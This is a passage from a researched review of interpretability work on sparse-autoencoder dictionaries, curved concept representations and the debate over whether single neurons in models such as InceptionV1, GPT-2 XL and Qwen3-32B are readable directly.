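An entry can fire only at positive strengths, so four entries, one in each direction along the two axes of a plane, can reproduce any point on a circle exactly. If the seven days of the week are equally common and lie on a circle of radius 1, the strengths of these entries add up to 1.27 on average, for a penalty of 1.27λ. A dictionary with one entry pointing at each day also reproduces every day exactly, but fires only one entry at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. The loss is therefore lower with seven entries, even though the days take up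 only two dimensions. If the days are separate states, seven is also a fair count of the concepts.

A smooth circle has no such natural number. With n evenly spaced entries and the best choice of strengths, the average penalty is

λ · n · tan(π/n) / π

| Entries on the circle | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27λ |
| 8 | 1.05λ |
| 24 | 1.006λ |

The penalty keeps falling towards λ as entries are added, so another entry always lowers it further. Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on a circle and saw them divide it into finer arcs as entries were added.

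An extra dictionary entry can either divide the circle into finer arcs or represent a new concept. With λ at 0.1, going from 8 entries to 24 on the circle lowers the loss by 0.005 each time the circle is active, or about 0.0003 per extra entry. An entry for a missing concept of strength 1 lowers the loss by 0.9 each time that concept occurs. Finer arcs therefore lower the total loss more only if the circle is active more than about 3,000 times as often as the missing concept, which is quite possible when the concepts still missing occur once in millions of tokens.

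Michaud and colleagues calculated how this would affect a count of concepts. They kept their rule that a concept's frequency falls with its rank i as i^−(1+α), and assumed that the loss on each shape falls as n^−β when n entries are assigned to it. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts a dictionary of N entries finds is proportional to N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α at 0.5, the value in their simulation, and β at 0.05, which they measured on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, doubling the dictionary adds only about 62 per cent more concepts.

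But the effect nearly disappeared when Michaud and colleagues let the strength of the concept vary, as it does in GPT-2's cones. The autoencoders then used only about two entries per dimension, or four for a circle. This is probably because an entry covering a narrow arc needs a threshold to keep it inactive on neighbouring arcs, and one fixed threshold cannot work for both weak and strong activations. Michaud and colleagues considered this result the best argument that autoencoders do not waste many entries on curved shapes in practice.

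### Counting characters in a line

The most detailed example from a commercial model concerns line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict a line break when the next word will not fit, although it receives only tokens and not their length on the page. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025, Anthropic researchers Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and found that Haiku adapted to every width by the third line.

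In a dictionary of 10 million entries, ten tracked the number of characters so far in the line. One fired between about 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. The team then averaged Haiku's activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. Reconstructions of the averages from the ten entries followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the entries' own directions.

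A curve is a sensible compromise for this task. Using 150 perpendicular directions would waste space. On a single straight line, the counts would be either so close together that neighbours were hard to tell apart or so far apart that some activations were enormous.

Here there is good evidence that the model computes with the shape itself. Some of Haiku's attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) transform the curve for the current count and a similar curve for the line width so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads therefore respond strongly when the line is nearly full. Replacing only the six-dimensional part of the activation with the one for another count changed whether Haiku broke the line. The string "@@" marks positions in records of code changes. As the researchers predicted, inserting it into ordinary text diverted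 these heads' attention and disrupted the line break.

If the quantity is one concept, a dictionary with ten entries for it overcounts tenfold. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces a "complexity tax" on the explanation. But the same family of entries appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, with some splitting by line width, so the number of entries did not simply grow with dictionary size. The dictionary also led the researchers to the curve. They had first tried probes but made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for or on which tokens.

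Dictionaries also split other ordered quantities among several entries. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2 2B, one entry detects text outside any brackets and others peak at particular depths of nested brackets. A single direction captures more than 90 per cent of the variation in bracket depth in the middle and later layers, so a dictionary can split a quantity this way even when its representation curves little.

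### Shapes spread over many entries

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire tested this more generally in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface in activation space. At one extreme, a dictionary could capture a manifold with a few entries that together span the space around it and fire for every point on it. At the other, it could split the manifold into small regions, each with its own entry. They call the middle case dilution, in which many partly redundant entries cover overlapping regions.

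Researchers trained dictionaries of five designs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. They then reconstructed each shape by adding entries one at a time, starting with the most useful. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of entries exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupies, an effect called dilution. For calendar years, some entries fired on a particular last digit, so once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. The examples for either kind of entry would not suggest a timeline to a reader.

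Entries that together form a shape can have labels that give no hint of it. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The 23 entries that make up this curve have labels such as words related to absorption, the token "Horde" in gaming contexts, and the names of parties in legal opinions.

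Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover whole shapes by grouping dictionary entries according to whether they tend to fire together or to exclude one another. This recovered known groups better than comparing the entries' directions, the method used to find the 2024 circles. It found the shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and one they had not known about, for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. They describe the procedure as a workaround because entries that respond to several things blur the groups. They also suggest that curved shapes explain some of the disagreement between dictionaries trained from different starting values.

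### Curvature and larger dictionaries

Curves could also account for part of what dictionaries fail to reconstruct. A curved surface is nearly flat close to any one point, and a few entries can copy the flat approximation. The gap between the surface and this approximation grows with the curvature and the square of the distance from the point. Two active entries can copy a circle exactly because it lies in a plane. Haiku's curve bends through six dimensions, but only two or three entries are active at a time, which is why the reconstruction has kinks.

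Zaher and colleagues measured the shape of activations at every layer of the two Gemma 2 models whose public dictionaries they had analysed. In the larger model, curvature alone accounted for 93 per cent of the variation between layers in how much extra dictionary entries helped. Curvature changes with depth, so depth could have been the real cause. To check, they left blocks of neighbouring layers out of the fit and predicted how much extra entries would help there. Curvature combined with intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which one can move along the shape, explained 83 and 96 per cent of the variation in the two models, more than any formula based on depth alone.

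They also trained dictionaries on 150 artificial shapes, varying intrinsic dimension and curvature separately. Intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, accounting for 82 per cent of the variation on its own, compared with 9 per cent for curvature. Curvature better predicted the error left by the largest dictionary, accounting for 51 per cent of the variation, compared with 23 per cent for intrinsic dimension. The dictionaries reproduced flat shapes almost perfectly.

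This could cause the floor in GPT-4's formula, as well as noise, but the evidence for a permanent floor is limited. The largest dictionary in the artificial experiment had 4,096 entries, and in the real models Zaher and colleagues had enough dictionary sizes to estimate a floor at only six layers. Those six estimates rose with curvature and intrinsic dimension, as expected.

### Why related concepts sit together

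*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that overlap between concepts can help a network when the concepts occur together, although the simplest picture of superposition treats overlap as noise that a network should keep small. The researchers recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.6 million chunks of Wikipedia text, then trained a small network to compress each record and recover it. The direction for "December" overlapped with the one for "Christmas", so the presence of one word helped the network recover the other.

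This arrangement also needs smaller weights, and training often penalizes large weights (weight decay). Giving each of 10,000 words a direction of length about 1 requires squared weights that add up to about 10,000. A network that compresses the words into 1,000 numbers by exploiting their correlations needs a total of about 1,000. The correlated arrangement appeared most clearly with weight decay or when the network had little room to represent the words, and words with related meanings then formed clusters.

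The months formed a circle in this network, though the network had never done calendar arithmetic. Neighbouring months appear in similar texts, and the circle was already visible in the word counts before training. A circle in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it to calculate. GPT-2 had a circle for months but answered only 10 of the 144 month questions correctly.

The shape also depended on how many numbers the network had for representing the concepts. With 12 artificial concepts that co-occurred in a cycle, a network with fewer than 6 numbers arranged them in a circle. With 6 to 10 numbers, it put them in opposite pairs, and with 12, it gave each concept its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

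### How much is curved

Nobody has measured what share of a large model's concepts are curved. The known examples include numbers, dates, colours, temperatures and positions in text, which mostly have a natural order that researchers could look for. Engels and colleagues recognised few other shapes among their 1,000 groups. They could not tell whether there were few to find or whether their method, which searched mainly for two-dimensional shapes, had missed them.

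Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, think that shapes that span several directions are very common. Each entry in their autoencoder responds to squares and products of the numbers in an activation, so a single entry can cover a region such as an ellipsoid. Entries that combined several directions reduced the reconstruction error. This shows that the shapes describe activations more efficiently, but not that the models use them as units.

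Directions remain a good approximation for many purposes. A single direction predicted the character count with an explained variance of 0.985, even though Haiku represents the count on a curve. The hour of the day turned out to depend mostly on a direction outside the weekday circle, where it had seemed to lie. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* calls direction-based methods "a useful tool" as long as people keep their limits in mind. The linear representation hypothesis needs only a small change to allow for circles. An activation can still be a sum of concepts, but some concepts take up a few dimensions instead of one.

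It is harder to put a limit on how much such families reduce the count of concepts. If all 12 million alive entries in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary belonged to families of ten, like the one for character counts, there would be 1.2 million families. If the families had 23 entries each, like the rhyme curve, there would be about 520,000. No study has shown that most entries belong to such families, and the entry for the Golden Gate Bridge has no obvious scale that it could be part of.

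## Neurons read directly: InceptionV1, Qwen3-32B and Kimi K3

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons in well-trained networks have one main job, and that larger networks have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. Cammarata rejects the belief behind dictionaries, probes and fitted curves that single neurons are too muddled to read. If Cammarata is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without first training a dictionary to untangle them.

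Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had helped build the opposite case. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that made polysemantic neurons famous, and he started the OpenAI project that in 2023 scored explanations of every neuron in a GPT-2 model. He describes the new essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis. The newsletter thezvi, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes his four-step argument. Cammarata first argues that networks learn only by grouping similar things, so nothing stops researchers from studying them directly. Second, he says this works better with modern models and tools than most people expect. Third, he says each neuron that someone explains makes the neurons connected to it easier to explain. His fourth step, which he labels highly speculative, is that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs.

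### The neuron for cats and cars

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google built in 2014. One of its neurons, 4e:55, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The 2020 paper "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" presented it as a clear example of a neuron that responds to unrelated concepts.

Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he noticed this in about five seconds, after studying the model for thousands of hours. The neuron also fires on the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds fox faces and V-shaped flames, and reports that rounded shapes drive its activation in the opposite direction. The neuron does not fire on a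 dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

The flames and the pool table are the best evidence that the neuron detects a V shape, because a neuron for "cats or cars" wouldn't be expected to respond to them. In a revision on 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is what they have in common. So the neuron has a single short description, but its firing alone isn't enough to tell whether the picture contains a cat, a car or a pool table. Later layers have to use other neurons to tell them apart. Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons like this in InceptionV1, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share.

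Cammarata also withdraws the example that introduced superposition to the field. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a neuron for cars seemed to spread its signal over several neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car signal in a combination of dog neurons and that later neurons would read it back. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

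### InceptionV1 retrained

In InceptionV1, neurons that responded to both cats and cars were a smaller problem than the last layer, where researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret. Cammarata blames the network's design, which gave the later layers more than they could learn properly, and weak tools, which made the result look worse than it was.

He retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, which other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn, and kept the model's size and training data the same. He judged 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the retrained network's last layer easy to interpret. He has put the network online so that others can check.

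This comparison is much cleaner than one between two unrelated models because the size and the data are held fixed. The result fits the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, in which the training procedure determined whether neurons ended up with one feature each. It fits less well with the 2023 test in which people read units from nine image models. Those models included GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), and people did no better on the newer designs. However, that test drew units at random from each model, while Cammarata's gain is largest in the last layer. It also used ordinary volunteers, while Cammarata has spent years looking at this network.

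Language models provide an earlier case in which a change of design made neurons easier to read. *Softmax Linear Units*, a 2022 study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, replaced the function that each neuron applies with one that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, and the largest numbers get most of the total. Each neuron's output is its number multiplied by its share. Suppose a concept puts 4 on one neuron and 0 on three others. The first neuron gets a share of 0.95, so its output is 3.8. If the concept instead puts 2 on each of the four, which makes an arrow of the same length, each neuron gets a share of ¼ and an output of 0.5, and the arrow's length falls from 4 to 1. This pushes training toward giving a concept its own neuron.

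The share of neurons that people could readily interpret rose from 35 to 60 per cent. The new function also made the model's predictions worse, but rescaling the layer's output restored their accuracy. Rescaling can enlarge the small, spread-out values again, so some concepts may have stayed mixed where the raters did not see them.

Cammarata also trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. Small networks had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. Larger networks had many car neurons, each for a particular kind.

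This resembles the way San Francisco split into eleven entries as the Sonnet dictionaries grew. But researchers choose the size of a dictionary, and two dictionaries for the same model can differ. A model's neurons are fixed once training ends, so everyone who studies the model studies the same ones. The number of concepts with their own neurons still depends on the size of the network. A small network has no neuron for vans or for sports cars, so if it can tell them apart, it must use a combination of neurons.

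### How a neuron grows offshoots

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemantic neurons to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron first learns to detect one thing, then extends to related things as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected unrelated things.

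The idea goes back to a 2021 paper on image models that Cammarata co-wrote before he had watched neurons change during training. He has since retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, which still produces untidy deep layers, and followed the least readable neurons he could find. These neurons spread into related subjects rather than arbitrary ones.

Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about which concepts share a neuron. If a network shares neurons between concepts to save room, those concepts should seldom occur together, because that minimizes interference, and they will often be unrelated. If a neuron branches from one concept into others, as in recursive generalization, the concepts should be alike. The 2023 toy argument for why a neuron might fire in two contexts doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it applies whether or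 not the contexts are related.

The prediction is hard to test by eye because people are good at finding links once they start looking. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball invents a neuron that fires on red sports cars, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among other things, and then reveals that Italy produces them all. Ball uses the example to illustrate how a jumble can make sense to the model, but it also shows how easily a clever reader could find a link between things that are unrelated. One check would be to pair jobs from different neurons at random and see how often the same reader finds a connection.

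In a large language model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on scrambled-looking strings in web addresses and on some Bengali. The strings were in Base64, a standard code for writing data as letters and digits, and when decoded they contained "pr" words. Translating the Bengali also suggested a link to "pr". Anyone can repeat the decoding, so the explanation doesn't rest only on someone's judgement that the examples are alike.

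### Two poles to a neuron

The language-model figures count "poles", and the reason lies in how recent models build their neurons. The neurons in the 2023 one-layer model used a ReLU, so their output was never negative. A neuron in a model such as Qwen3 multiplies two readings of the residual stream x:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The first reading acts as a gate. If it is 5, a second reading of 3 gives an output of about 15, and a second reading of −3 gives about −15. If the gate reads −5, the output is close to zero in both cases. The neuron then multiplies a fixed direction, w, by its output, a, and adds the result to the residual stream.

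The positive and negative outputs are the neuron's two poles. They can respond to entirely different texts, and they push the residual stream in opposite directions. The audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, treated them separately:

| Poles in Qwen3-32B | Share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
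| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

Counting each pole separately is reasonable because each has its own effect on the model. But a neuron that responds to tax law at one pole and tennis at the other then counts as two clean poles, while a rater who looked at the whole neuron would call it polysemantic.

Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and gives several reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. One is that they depend on how far down a neuron's range one looks. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Including these weak activations mostly adds related things to a neuron's job, so it lowers the share of neurons with a single job more than the share that a person can make sense of.

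Researchers can define a strong activation by a percentile, such as the top 0.1 per cent of tokens, or by a fraction of the neuron's highest value. A percentile can make a neuron that responds to one rare thing seem to respond to many unrelated ones. If that thing occurs once in a million tokens, the neuron fires about 10 times in a sample of 10 million, but the top 0.1 per cent contains 10,000 tokens, nearly all of them irrelevant. Cammarata prefers to use each neuron's own range, though he says that percentiles are more common today.

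Cammarata's tool can also miss real connections. It flagged some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated to ships, but in many of these the neuron was predicting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. In small samples that he examined more closely, and for strong activations, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97 per cent.

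He doubts that a single score matters much and says he restored one because early readers felt lost without it. In the passage that Ball quotes, he describes neurons as controlling the flow of information through the network and calls monosemanticity "almost the wrong question". He would rather ask what a neuron lets through and blocks.

### GPT-2 XL, then and now

GPT-2 XL allows the most direct comparison with earlier work because OpenAI examined the same model in 2023, finding 1.7 per cent of its neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata now puts the share with one main meaning at about 70 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. He used modern AI tools to study a random sample of 500 neurons, so sampling error alone is about 4 percentage points either way.

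GPT-2 XL did not change between the two counts, so the difference comes entirely from the tools and the standard. OpenAI's project counted a neuron if an automatic explanation predicted its activations with a correlation above 0.7, which means accounting for about half of their variation. An explanation can correctly name a neuron's main subject and still fail this test. Mowshowitz likewise says the essay's headline rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison.

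The rise from 70 per cent in GPT-2 XL to 90 per cent in Qwen3-32B is the essay's main numerical evidence that newer and larger language models have cleaner neurons. But the two models differ in size, training text and kind of neuron, and the Qwen figure counts poles rather than whole neurons. GPT-2's neurons hardly ever have a sizeable negative output, so they have in effect only one pole. The image networks are better evidence about size, because Cammarata varied the size of a single design.

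Kimi K3, a flagship model from Moonshot AI, is the largest model the essay names. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but leaves the details for a companion paper. The essay's summary has no separate percentages for Kimi K3.

### What counts as one job

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told reporters that the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with one meaning. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, IBTimes UK reports. The "iy" neuron has one job if "do it yourself" is an offshoot of "iy", but two if a job has to be something a person would recognise as one concept. Both readings fit the same evidence about when the neuron fires.

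Nanda also objects that even if each neuron makes sense alone, it could play a quite different role when it fires together with others. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects combines with a representation of socks as part of a plan to take over the world, and a complete list of neuron labels would not reveal the plan.

MIT Technology Review collected other doubts, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's figure is compatible with the 90 per cent, because a label such as "V shape" describes what a neuron responds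 to, while most of a model's workings lie in how neurons compute their outputs from one another.

The reception was otherwise excited, at least outside the field. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon predicted that people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history". A post quoted by Mowshowitz reported that much of the enthusiasm came from OpenAI staff who do not work on interpretability, while researchers who do, including Leo Gao, the first author of the GPT-4 dictionary study, thought it was fine. Money was also at stake, since OpenAI had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and Sam Altman took a particular interest in this work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

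Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far. He told MIT Technology Review that the news was not a full solution and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. In the essay, he partly answers Nanda by comparing a network to a crossword, in which every solved word limits the words that cross it. He expects that mapping a whole network may be easier than picking out one part of it. On this view, many smaller mechanisms would contribute to deceptive behaviour, and a researcher would find them by mapping the neurons around them rather than searching for a single deception neuron. No one has yet mapped a language model this completely, so this answer is unproven.

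### The companion paper

Goodfire published the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November 2026. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller model than Kimi K3. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model: each layer has many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

The team first tested how many activations matter. On each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. At a loss of 2, this would raise perplexity by about 6 per cent. Most of the neurons' influence came from the top and bottom 3 per cent of their ranges, which supports Cammarata's decision to give more weight to strong activations.

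They then asked what each neuron does rather than what it means. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier parts of the model drove the neuron and which later parts used its output, then grouped activations with similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron responds mainly to Colorado and has a rare second mode for "tornado". Tigges and colleagues write that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. A majority is also a weaker result than 90 per cent, though it applies to a different model and a different test.

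The last part bears most directly on the complaint that a label can be a lucky guess. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and other tests used only the descriptions:

- A judge model decided whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of the real ones repaired 73 per cent of the damage from switching the neuron off, out of the damage that was possible to repair.
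- A model wrote new text to activate the neuron. Some of it made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The 95 per cent result is the weakest of these, because a much too broad description can pass a test against random text, as was possible in the early scoring of dictionaries. A wrong description makes it harder to write a record-breaking text, but that test covers only the top of the neuron's range and would not reveal an extra job that the description leaves out. The 73 per cent result is the most informative, because it measures what the model loses when the description replaces the neuron.

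### Neurons needed per token

The sparsity result came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a version of the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

In all four families of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. For Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the number of neurons needed rose in every family, because larger models have so many more of them.

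| Family | Parameters | Rise in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These figures show the scale of the problem Nanda raised. About 286,000 neurons have to act together on each token to keep Gemma 3 27B's predictions almost intact, so labels for single neurons are only the start of an explanation. The figures don't measure whether each neuron has only one function.

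inneratom-ai point out that the 7.8 per cent for Goodfire's own model leaves out the shared expert in each layer, which every token uses. When the shared experts are counted, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18 per cent of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together, instead of taking the same number from each layer, reduces this to 12 per cent.

Their other finding affects any claim about very large models, because these commonly use experts. Neurons inside experts look unusually selective, with their strongest activations on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sends them. If a router sent one expert only legal text, its neurons might seem to specialise in contracts just because they received no other kind of text. In two models, the researchers sorted the same tokens with a general-purpose clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked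 almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens first. The researchers have not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the router depends much less on which token it is handling. They plan a separate labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure.

### Evidence from outside Goodfire

Work on neurons had begun to recover before Cammarata's essay. In November 2025, the research lab Transluce released *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, in which Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, meaning that a similarly small number of units is enough to account for a piece of behaviour. Their method uses gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to an answer, much like the attribution score for entries in Sonnet, and keeps the neurons that contribute most.

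About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice between "is" and "are" on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. The researchers also asked for the capital of the state that contains a given city, a question Anthropic had studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary. They found small sets of neurons for the separate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. This needed no dictionary and so no extra training.

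The hundred neurons for a verb and the 286,000 for Gemma's predictions don't conflict, because the first test covers a single choice between two words and the second covers every token in ordinary text. Sparsity doesn't guarantee readability, since a hundred neurons could control the verb even if nobody could describe any of them. The steps in the capitals question show that some neurons are easy to describe, though. The sparsity itself removes one of the main arguments for dictionaries, that neurons spread each computation too widely to trace.

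In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons write into the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. They read each neuron's output direction with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a direction tends to make the model produce. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

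One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely, since the tool is called John the Ripper. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, and an automatic description based on them did not mention John.

This partly explains why neurons had seemed so unreadable. But the neuron only promotes the name "John". It does not separate the hacker's tool from the evangelist, which are two different concepts, so the rest of the network has to keep track of which John is under discussion. The 1 per cent figure also concerns two concepts at the same moment, so a neuron that did unrelated things on different occasions would pass.

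Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. A second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested neurons on practical tasks, choosing them by their descriptions and outputs. The neurons detected harmful text better than searches by keyword or similarity, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in retrained models. Dictionaries had also done worse than labelled classifiers at detection, but unlike dictionaries, the neurons needed no additional training to obtain.

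### Clean neurons and the count of concepts

Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles. If 90 per cent of the poles have one main job, about 2.9 million do, and nobody chose that number when building a tool. These poles do not represent 2.9 million different concepts, because neurons in different layers can do the same job, and jobs such as "V shape" or "raise the word John" do not each match one thing a person would name. No one has published a count of the distinct concepts.

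Even if each neuron represented a single concept, superposition would remain elsewhere in the network. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, and Qwen3-32B has about 320 neurons for each of the stream's 5,120 dimensions, so these directions cannot all be perpendicular. Cammarata argues against the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts in the same neuron, but later layers still have to read overlapping directions in the residual stream, where Anthropic and OpenAI trained their largest dictionaries.
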